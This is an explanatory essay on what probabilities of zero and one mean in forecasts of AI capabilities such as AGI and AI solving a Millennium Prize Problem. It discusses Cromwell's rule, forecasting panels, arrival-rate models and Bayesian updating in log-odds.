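# Probabilities of zero and one in forecasts of AI capabilities

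## What does a probability of zero or one say about a future AI capability?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Most people make them in words, which vary in strength. Suppose that in the summer of 2025 three people considered the claim that an AI system would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. (These are seven hard mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) recounts their unveiling in Paris in 2000.) One person called the claim unlikely, another called it impossible, and the third gave it "0%". If an AI system did solve one in time, the second person would have been wrong, but the first might not have been, because "unlikely" allows for the event. "0%" looks like an exact way to say "impossible", though in conversation it is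 often a small probability rounded down.

Probabilities range from zero, which means certainty that an event will not happen, to one, which means certainty that it will. People who forecast AI often express these extremes in words, such as when they call artificial general intelligence (AGI) impossible or inevitable. AGI means AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. Read as probabilities, "impossible" means exactly zero and "inevitable" means exactly one.

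Translating loosely between words and numbers can do damage. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter recalls that in 1961 American military chiefs gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. In the report that reached President Kennedy, this had become "a fair chance". The Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead and failed badly. British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 75 percent.

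### Credence, chance and evidence

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) described a way to measure one by comparing it with drawing a ball at random from an urn. The urn holds N balls, identical except for color, and R of them are red. If you think an event is exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball, your probability for the event is R/N. A credence of one in a million matches an urn with a million balls, one of them red.

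A credence of exactly zero matches the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn that has none. Someone who holds it about an AI proof by 2027 would rather have a prize depend on drawing the only red ball from an urn than on the proof, even if the urn held a trillion balls or any larger number.

Chance is the objective probability of an event, fixed by how the world is, not by what anyone knows. Spiegelhalter uses a coin toss to distinguish it from credence. He asks people for the probability of heads before the toss, and most say "50–50". He then tosses the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. The coin has already landed, so the chance of heads is now one or zero. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat "50–50". They are right to, because nothing they know favors either side.

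Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin. The chance of heads is then one from the start, but the audience's answer of one half is still sensible, because the coin looks ordinary and they trust him. One half is the epistemic probability of heads, the degree of confidence that the available evidence supports. A person's credence can differ from the epistemic probability. For example, a spectator with a lucky feeling might be 90% confident of tails even though the evidence supports one half.

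The covered coin matters for AI because the future may be like it. Perhaps the present state of the world already determines whether an AI system will pass some test by 2040. If so, the chance is zero or one today. But that does not tell anyone which of the two it is, and so it gives nobody a reason to hold a credence of zero or one. (Spiegelhalter himself doubts that objective chances exist at all, outside quantum physics and perhaps a few well-controlled cases such as dice and roulette wheels. Forecasters can leave that dispute open.)

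A single event can't prove a 30% forecast right or wrong, so people judge forecasters over many events. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. For example, about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% probability happen.

### What "impossible" can mean

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. An AI system that wins every game of chess it plays, including games against an identical copy of itself, is logically impossible, since both copies would have to win the same game. Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. A chatbot running on Mars that answers a question from Earth within one second is logically possible but physically impossible, because light takes about three minutes to travel between the planets even when they are at their closest.

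Something is epistemically possible for a person if what that person knows does not rule it out. On 8 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The question, open for roughly 90 years, was whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations. The announcement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day before, it was epistemically possible for a newspaper reader that AI would go another decade without solving any of the seven problems, but it was not possible for the OpenAI researchers who already had the proof.

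"Impossible" can mean different things when applied to an AI capability. Often the speaker means only that they cannot see how it would come about, which describes their own understanding rather than the capability.

### Capability, test and deadline

A forecast needs a stated capability, a test that settles whether AI systems have it, and a deadline before anyone can sensibly give it a probability, including zero or one. Tetlock and Karger (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". In their panel, known as LEAP, 339 experts are asked precise questions every month.

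Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on grading AI forecasts, discusses a forecast that has no test. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", without defining AGI. Benaich grades his predictions a year later, so in the autumn of 2027 somebody will have to decide whether AGI has arrived, with no agreed way to do it.

The Millennium Prize question that LEAP put to its panel in August and September 2025 specifies a capability, the criteria for judging it and the deadlines. The capability is that AI solves one of the problems or substantially assists in solving it. A problem counts as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is. Assistance counts as substantial if five mathematicians in the relevant field agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably could not have come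 about without the AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

Dan Mayland, a professional "superforecaster" (someone whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate), explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He gave such a low number for 2027 mainly because the prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and its recognition. A proof would have to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, and he thought the odds of that were negligible.

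In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result the day it appeared. Most people would say that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem with more than a year to spare. But the result did not meet LEAP's test, and it cannot do so before September 2028, the earliest the two years can be up. Mayland's 2% looks like a good forecast for the question he was asked, but it would have been a bad forecast of what AI could do, which is how anyone who heard the number without the test would have understood it.

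Small changes in wording produce a different proposition. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so help from human mathematicians could disqualify a solution, and the two-year wait does not apply. At one point its 17 forecasters had a combined median of December 2035. Mayland warned that a poorly defined question might lead to "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

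The probability depends on the deadline as much as on the test. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100, so a later deadline can't lower the probability. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The test was whether most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability of AGI before 2100. On the assumption that it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

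Those later figures are easy to misread, because they hold only if AGI arrives this century. To get the plain probability of AGI by a given year, multiply:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- before 2100: 0.80

This is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people, but it shows that the panel considered "AGI by 2050" somewhat less likely than not and "AGI by 2100" probable. The panel's medians may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters had expected even slower progress than the experts.

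A forecast of whether AGI will ever arrive includes every century after 2100 and has no deadline, so no one will ever be able to confirm that "never" was correct. A person can consistently give AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 80% by 2100 and 95% ever. Sceptics about the near term often hold views like this. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, defining AGI as a system that learns quickly and efficiently rather than merely having a large stock of skills. Bouchard argues that AGI in this sense is far away, not that it will never come.

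### Cromwell's rule

The best-known advice about probabilities of zero and one comes from Lindley's *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980). The ordinary rules of probability allow a person to give an event a probability of zero, but Lindley proposed an extra requirement that if a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should get a probability of zero. A well-formed capability forecast is the simplest such case because it has two outcomes: AI systems either pass the test by the deadline or they don't.

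Lindley's reason was that under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a probability that starts at zero stays there whatever anyone observes. He thought this "unreasonably rigid". In a passage from his book *Making Decisions*, which Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces, he advised leaving "a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", even if only one in a million. Otherwise, he wrote, you would be unmoved even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

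Lindley also suggested the name, tentatively and in brackets. In August 1650 Oliver Cromwell, leading an English army in Scotland, wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, which had sided with his enemies. He begged its members to "think it possible" that they might be mistaken. They were not persuaded, and a month later he beat the Scottish army at Dunbar. A London edition of the letter, which an Oxford archive lists under Cromwell's name as *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*, came out the same year.

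Cromwell's rule, in its usual form, is that only logical truths and falsehoods should get a prior probability of 1 or 0, where a prior is the probability a person holds before new evidence comes in. Lindley illustrated the exception with the millionth digit of π, which a long and accurate calculation can establish. He held that logic, but not experience, can put a probability at zero or one. Under a related principle in philosophy, called regularity, anything possible must get a probability above zero. Philosophers disagree about whether this principle holds and which kind of possibility it concerns.

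### Rounding to zero and meaning zero

Many people who say "0%" do not mean exactly zero, so Cromwell's rule does not apply to them. A probability below 1 in 200 becomes 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent, as does one below 1 in 2,000 when rounded to one decimal place. Similarly, "100%" can mean 99.6%.

In September 2026, TMZ's *Nvidia CEO Claims There's A '0% Chance' World Will End From A.I* reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. His forecast was about a catastrophe rather than a capability, but a probability of zero is ambiguous in both cases. He may have meant exactly zero, or he may equally have meant a number too small to be worth discussing. Most people mean the latter when they say there is no chance of their house burning down tonight, since they still pay for insurance.

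Other forecasters have flatly ruled out an event while giving it a probability above zero. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had "pretty much ruled this out" about an event to which he gave 2%. Bouchard published a post titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, which gives a date but no probability, some months before giving the estimate of under 1 in 1,000. Lindley's urn is a quick way to find out what a speaker means. A questioner asks whether the speaker would rather have a prize depend on the event or on drawing the one red ball from an urn of a thousand balls, then a million, then a billion. Most people will switch to the event at some point, and the chance of drawing the red ball at that point is roughly the probability they give the event.

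Rounding does little harm as long as the forecaster can undo it. Lindley himself accepted that scientists could use a simplified model that gives some possibilities zero probability, provided they were ready to drop it when the data turned out strange. A forecaster who writes "0%" for one chance in ten thousand can likewise return to the original estimate, but a forecaster who means exactly zero has no other estimate to return to. The argument over using zero and one is about this second forecaster, and about whether anything we could know of a future AI capability would justify a credence of exactly zero or one.

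## If a capability is physically possible, how probable is it?

Physical possibility depends only on the laws of nature, while a forecast also depends on what people do. In *Constructor Theory*, David Deutsch (2012) calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a machine could perform it or how well the machine could keep its ability to do so. One of his examples of a task is turning a structure like the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself. The tower contains about 7,300 tonnes of iron, enough for models of 7 grams each. No law of nature prevents this, but almost certainly nobody will ever do it.

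People sometimes decide not to build something because they know what it would do. Deutsch mentions engineers who conclude that a proposed structure would collapse, which may be why it is never built. Similarly, a physically possible AI system might never be built if everyone expected it to be a disaster.

People can also reasonably give a positive credence to something the laws of nature forbid. Deutsch compares two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine fails. One is that a particular axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, and the other is that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both are true, but an inventor who knows only the first may waste years trying to improve the axle. His chance of success is zero, but before physicists discovered that energy is conserved, an inventor had no good reason to set his credence at zero.

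Philosophers' standard example of a truth that could not have been otherwise, but that people still had to discover, is that water is H₂O. On the usual view, a liquid made of anything else would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same. Chemists learned only in the 1780s that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and they disagreed for decades about the proportions of the atoms. A chemist in 1770 who was certain of the formula would have been right by luck. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, uses the example against a version of the regularity principle that forbids certainty only about things that could have been otherwise. That version permits certainty about the composition of water, even though the evidence for it is experimental and so open to revision.

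The same holds for AI. The laws of nature either allow a digital computer to do everything a skilled professional does at a desk or forbid it, and the answer has always been the same. People can know that one of these must be true without knowing which.

### What the human brain proves

The easiest way to show that something is possible is to give an example. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a paper on forecasting AGI, calls the human brain "an existence proof of a generally intelligent system". Brains are physical objects, so the laws of nature allow at least one kind of physical object to have general intelligence. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that general intelligence may still be impossible outside biology.

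The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out a longer argument with three premises:

1. The brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine, simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI, by which Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

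He concludes that such AI will arrive within centuries unless a "defeater" prevents it, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop it. Only the first premise is about brains as they are now, and their existence does little to support the second, which is a forecast about technology.

The brain's existence doesn't settle whether digital hardware can support general intelligence. Some arguments that AGI is impossible rest on the claim that it can't. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies to such arguments that people could then build an artificial system that uses the same processes as the brain. If so, AGI would be possible, but it would not run on the chips that AI companies buy today.

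We also can't infer from the brain what an artificial version would cost, and it might cost a thousand times more than human labor. No single brain meets the more demanding definitions of AGI, since nobody is an expert in every profession, and the nearest living example is a large group of people.

The brain's existence also doesn't show when AGI will come. In a second argument, Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Evolution was also very slow. The oldest undisputed fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) in *The Future of Humanity*, and *Homo sapiens* appeared only about 100,000 years ago. If people were a thousand times faster, they would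 still take more than three million years.

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put his credence that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

### Deutsch's argument from universal computation

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argues that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in as much detail as anyone likes, whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do what a brain does, and an ordinary computer could run it.

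The first premise goes back to *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985). The paper states, as a principle of physics, that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that is finite in the relevant sense. The principle could have been false, since it is not a theorem of mathematics. It fails for classical physics combined with Alan Turing's universal machine, because classical quantities vary continuously and Turing's machine works in discrete steps. Deutsch therefore described a quantum version of the machine.

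Deutsch's claim in the essay that universality follows from the known laws of physics is too strong. The basic postulates of quantum theory do not by themselves rule out processes that no computer could simulate, and physicists lack an agreed theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Still, no one has found such a process in a brain or anywhere else, so universality deserves high credence.

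Deutsch accepts that experiments can overturn a physical principle. In *Constructor Theory* he recalls that in the 1920s energy seemed to go missing when certain atomic nuclei decayed. Wolfgang Pauli preserved the conservation of energy by guessing that unknown particles carried away the missing energy, and his guess later explained other observations. If it had explained nothing else, Deutsch says, physicists would have abandoned both the guess and the principle. So even the conservation of energy should have a credence slightly below one, and it is hard to justify a higher credence for the universality of computation.

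Deutsch's argument also assumes that the computer has enough time and memory. The argument would be just as sound if a computer needed a century to emulate one second of thought, but that computer would have no practical use. Forecasts of AGI usually concern what a machine will do at a useful speed and price, not what some computer could do in principle.

Deutsch's views show that someone can believe AGI is possible without expecting it soon. In the same essay, he wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming one than Turing would have been. He wrote this before large language models, but he doesn't count progress in AI as progress towards AGI. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin summarises Deutsch's position in a later talk as "inevitable but very hard", with no sign that AGI is imminent.

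### From possible to built

Anything that people build must have been possible. The probability that they will build AGI by a date T is therefore the product of two others:

P(built by T) = P(possible) × P(built by T, given possible)

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that AGI is physically possible. If it is, she thinks there is a 50% probability that someone will build it by 2060. Her forecast for 2060 is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If Deutsch convinced her that AGI is certainly possible, her forecast would rise only to 0.50. Most of her doubt is about whether someone will build AGI by 2060 if it is possible, and neither the existence of the brain nor the universality of computation is much evidence about that.

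Under the formula, the forecaster can give a probability of exactly zero only if she is certain that AGI is impossible, or certain that nobody will build it by the deadline even if it is possible. She can give exactly one only if she is certain both that it is possible and that someone will build it by then.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, separates doubt about whether AGI is possible from doubt about when it will be built. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His method deliberately ignores how far AI has come and uses only the effort people have put into building AGI and the fact that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020. In his central case, he puts an initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible and arrives at a 20% probability of AGI by 2100. Most of the remaining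 80% therefore covers cases where AGI is possible but arrives later. The forecast is old and leaves out the evidence that has since moved most forecasters, but it shows that a forecaster can give AGI a low probability this century without thinking it impossible.

The word "possible" has another meaning in some forecasts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a 35% probability that it will not be "possible and financially feasible" before 2070 to build APS systems, its term for highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation. It considers separately whether anyone would have strong incentives to build them. The laws of nature will not change by 2070, so "possible" here means possible with the technology and money available at the time.

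It often helps to separate practical feasibility from physical possibility, which splits the forecast into three factors. Someone might be 95% confident that AGI is physically possible, 70% confident that it will be feasible by 2070 if it is possible, and 90% confident that someone will build it by then if it is feasible. Their probability that someone will build AGI by 2070 is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 0.60. The last factor can be small even when the first two are close to one. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, but nobody has developed it.

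### Is whatever is possible inevitable?

Many people who accept this still think that a physically possible capability will eventually be built. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of technology, and a ban would only delay such AI. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

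Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies when they met.

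This is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell. It is weaker evidence that people will eventually invent everything possible, because a list of inventions can't include possible machines that nobody ever thought of or managed to build.

Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so its absence for a single generation is little evidence about technologies that bring benefits quickly. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on strong incentives as well as on physical possibility.

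Bostrom states a more careful version, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He gives two ways this could be false. A technology could be consistent with the laws of nature but too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or people could be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere.

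The conjecture leaves people free to choose which technologies to develop first. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, argues that they can do this by speeding up some technologies relative to others. This could be true even if all of those technologies eventually arrive. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the major debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, more than disagreements about the technology itself. A little mathematics can make part of the disagreement more precise.

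### Arrival rates

Assume that AGI is possible, and let h be its yearly rate of arrival: roughly, the probability that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. If h never changes, the probability that AGI has arrived after t years is

1 − exp(−ht)

where exp is the exponential function. At a rate of 3% a year (h = 0.03), this comes to 70% after 40 years and 95% after a century. It approaches one as time goes on, though it never gets there by any particular date. This is the idea behind "given enough time", and it depends on the rate staying up forever.

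The rate might instead fall. Researchers may try the most promising ideas first, or investors may lose patience. Suppose the rate after t years is h·exp(−t/τ), where τ (the Greek letter tau) sets how slowly it declines. The yearly rates then add up, over the whole future, to hτ, and the probability that AGI ever arrives is

1 − exp(−hτ)

With h = 0.03 and τ = 40 years, hτ is 1.2 and the probability that AGI ever arrives is about 70%. In the other 30% of cases it never arrives, even though it is always possible and the search never formally ends.

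Something might also end the search for good. Let s be the yearly rate of permanent stopping, for example through the collapse of civilization or a ban that never lapses. If h and s are both constant, arrival and stopping are in a race, and the probability that arrival comes first is

h/(h + s)

With h = 0.03 and s = 0.01, this is 75%.

Deutsch gives an example of such a race in *Constructor Theory*. Because molecules are always moving randomly, the parts of a car assemble spontaneously at an extremely low rate. But they rust away far faster, so without a factory a car is overwhelmingly unlikely to appear. Here h is tiny compared with s, and waiting longer does not help.

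The table below compares these cases and adds one in which the rate falls more gently, as h/(1 + t/τ). The rate starts at 3% a year in all four cases, and τ is 40 years in those where it falls.

| Time from now | Constant rate | Rate falls exponentially | Rate falls gently | Constant rate, with a 1% yearly rate of permanent stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 70% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| 100 years | 95% | 67% | 78% | 74% |
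| 200 years | 99.8% | 70% | 88% | 75% |
| Ever | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |

The two falling rates give almost the same probability after 40 years, 53% and 56%. But AGI has a 30% probability of never arriving under one of them and is certain to arrive eventually under the other. This difference depends on how quickly the rate falls centuries from now, and nobody has any evidence about that. So a person could have an excellent forecast for the next 40 years and still be unable to say whether AGI is inevitable.

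Temporary bans and setbacks matter less. If the arrival rate is constant, a ban that stops all work for 30 years delays the whole probability curve by 30 years and leaves the eventual probability at one. Barnett and colleagues expect bans to work like this. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that work stops permanently would lower the eventual probability to 99.7%. AGI is literally inevitable only if it is certainly possible, its arrival rate doesn't fall too quickly, and nothing can ever stop the work for good.

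In practice nobody knows the rate. Davidson starts with a model in which the yearly probability of AGI is constant but unknown, an approach that goes back to Laplace's rule of succession. In this model, a forecaster should lower her estimate of the rate as the years pass without AGI, even if the true rate never changes. Suppose she thinks rates of 3% and 0.03% a year are equally likely, which makes her average about 1.5%. After 50 years without AGI, she should think the higher rate is only 18% likely, and her average falls to about 0.6%.

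The same reasoning applies to cloning. If its yearly rate of arrival had been 10% since it became feasible, the probability of seeing none in 30 years would be 5%. At a yearly rate of 3%, it would be 41%. So Barnett and colleagues are right that one generation is too short to show that cloning will never happen, though it is long enough to count against a high rate.

### What LEAP's 80% leaves out

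In LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as human labor, and outperform strong professionals, judged by their performance in 2025, at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median was also 80%. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

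The other 20% is easily mistaken for the probability that AGI is impossible. It can contain any of these:

- AGI of this kind is physically impossible, or impossible with any hardware that people can make.
- It is possible, but running it costs ten times as much as employing people.
- A war or a permanent ban ends the work.
- A government or company builds AGI and keeps it for itself, so it is never commercially available.
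- AI systems outperform professionals in every office job except one.
- AGI exists, but half the panel disagrees, or the panel no longer exists to be asked.
- It arrives in 2110.

An expert who answered 80% could therefore be almost certain that AGI is physically possible. Unless she expects the panel to declare AGI by mistake, the highest probability she can give to AGI being impossible is 20%, and that would leave zero for everything else on the list.

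The panel's dates may also be too late. In the same survey, experts forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

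The experts' median answers on AGI imply roughly a 20% probability that it arrives by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 80% by the end of the century. The experts also gave a 75% probability that AGI arrives by 2065 if it arrives this century, which implies a 60% probability by 2065. These probabilities correspond to arrival rates of about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century.

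The probability that AGI ever arrives depends on how that last rate changes after 2100. If it stayed at 2% a year, AGI would eventually arrive in all of the remaining 20% of cases. If it fell exponentially from 2100 with τ = 40 years, AGI would arrive in only about 55% of those cases, leaving a 9% probability that it never arrives. The panel's answers fit both assumptions equally well, because LEAP's questions didn't cover anything after 2100.

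## What goes wrong when a credence is exactly zero or one?

The most common objection to a credence of exactly zero or one is that the person who holds it can't revise it. A forecast about AI usually needs revising several times before its deadline, as new systems and test results come out.

The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization: when a person learns some evidence E, her new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E. Bayes' theorem shows how to work this out:

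P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is her credence in H beforehand, P(E given H) is how probable the evidence is if H is true, and P(E) is how probable she thought the evidence was overall. If P(H) is zero, her updated credence is also zero whatever evidence she sees, provided she gave that evidence some probability beforehand. This holds even if it makes no sense to ask how probable E is given something with no probability, because the top of the fraction is the probability that H and E are both true, which can't be higher than P(H). A credence of one in H is a credence of zero in H being false, so it can't change either.

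*Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the rule with the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun bending starlight, as Einstein had predicted. The result surprised most physicists, and a surprising result that a theory predicted should greatly raise one's credence in the theory. But a physicist whose credence in Einstein's theory started at exactly zero would have had to keep it there. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis's complaint that such a person "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

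### Three results

Take the claim that an AI system will be able to do the whole job of a research chemist by the end of 2030. Suppose three relevant results come out over the next two years, and each is 20 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The number 20 is the likelihood ratio.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Updating on a result means multiplying the odds by its likelihood ratio. A credence of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The three results each have a likelihood ratio of 20, so together they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. That gives odds of 8,000 to 999, or a credence of about 89%. Someone who began at zero has odds of 0 to 1, and multiplying those by 8,000 leaves their credence at zero.

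| Starting credence | After one result | After two | After three | Results needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 98% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 89% | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 5 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 in 125 million | 10 |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero | Never |

The same thing happens with a credence of one. If a person is 99.9% confident of the claim and then sees three disappointing results, each 20 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, her credence falls to 11%. Someone who called the claim inevitable and meant it literally would stay at 100%.

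Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning one result wouldn't help us predict the others. AI results often aren't independent. A new model may do well on three chemistry tests for the same reason, and the three results may then provide little more evidence than one.

### Absurdly small numbers

The row for one in a trillion shows a limit of the advice to avoid zero. That forecaster has obeyed Cromwell's rule, Lindley's advice to reserve zero and one for matters of logic. But for practical purposes she has learned nothing from three strong results, because her credence is still below one in a hundred million.

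Seeing an AI chemist at work might not convince her either. Suppose she thinks that, even if no such system existed, she would still have a one in a million chance of seeing an equally convincing demonstration, because of fraud or some mistake. The likelihood ratio is then at most a million, so her credence rises from one in a trillion to at most about one in a million.

People overcome tiny credences every day. When a lottery draws six numbers from 49, any particular combination has a probability of about one in 14 million, yet everyone believes the newspaper that prints the winning numbers. The newspaper is strong evidence because a misprint would almost certainly produce some other combination. Even if one printed result in a thousand were wrong, the likelihood ratio would be about 14 billion. Reports of AI achievements are weaker evidence, because someone who exaggerates what an AI system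 can do is quite likely to claim the very achievement that the forecaster has ruled out.

Some philosophers, including Lewis, have proposed replacing zero with an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They proposed this mainly to handle infinite sets of outcomes. Easwaran points out that it doesn't make people less stubborn, because a person can raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one only by learning something else to which she gave an infinitesimal or zero credence. So a credence above zero does not guarantee that a person can learn, because it may still be too small for the evidence she might realistically see to move it.

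### Log-odds and infinite evidence

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns this multiplication into addition. Log-odds in decibels are ten times the base-ten logarithm of the odds. A credence of 50% is at 0 decibels, 0.1% is at about −30, and one in a trillion is at −120. A result with a likelihood ratio of 20 adds 13 decibels, whatever the starting credence. Three such results add 39, which raises 0.1% to +9 decibels, or 89%, but raises one in a trillion only to −81. Probabilities of zero and one are at minus and plus infinity.

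Read the Sequences' *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, makes the best-known argument from log-odds. On the ordinary probability scale, 99.99% and 99.999% are closer together than 50.2% and 50.3%. In log-odds, the first two are 10 decibels apart and the second two less than 0.02. Yudkowsky prefers log-odds because the distance between two credences equals the evidence needed to move from one to the other. Zero and one are infinitely far from every credence between them, so reaching either takes infinitely strong evidence. He proposes that zero and one should not count as probabilities, just as infinity does not count as an integer.

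One objection is that zero and one are infinitely far away only on the log-odds scale, and are at a finite distance like any other numbers when converted back to ordinary probabilities. A bank balance of zero also has a logarithm of minus infinity, yet people often reach it.

Evidence multiplies odds, and multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by positive numbers never gives zero, however many times someone does it. This is true whether they write their credences as probabilities, odds or decibels. The bank account is different because withdrawals subtract from the balance, so a few of them can empty it.

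The one exception is a result that could not occur unless H were true. Its likelihood ratio is infinite, so seeing it raises the credence in H to one in a single step. But to treat a result this way, a person must already have given a credence of zero to seeing it if H is false, so her new certainty depends on an earlier one.

The other objection is that probability theory needs the number one. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, because one or the other must be true. Yudkowsky replies that even a die is not certain to land on a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. He is right about dice, but this doesn't answer the objection, because "the die will land on a number from 1 to 6, or it won't" is still true if the die lands on its edge or a meteor hits it.

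Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how someone can lose money by being less than certain of a statement that must be true. If she values a one-dollar bet on it at 99 cents, she should be willing to sell the bet for 99 cents. The bet must pay out a dollar, so she loses a cent whatever happens. Yudkowsky concedes that mathematicians would have to prove many standard theorems again without a probability of one, and he presents his position partly as a preference, saying he would like to be "a probability theorist who doesn’t believe in absolute certainty".

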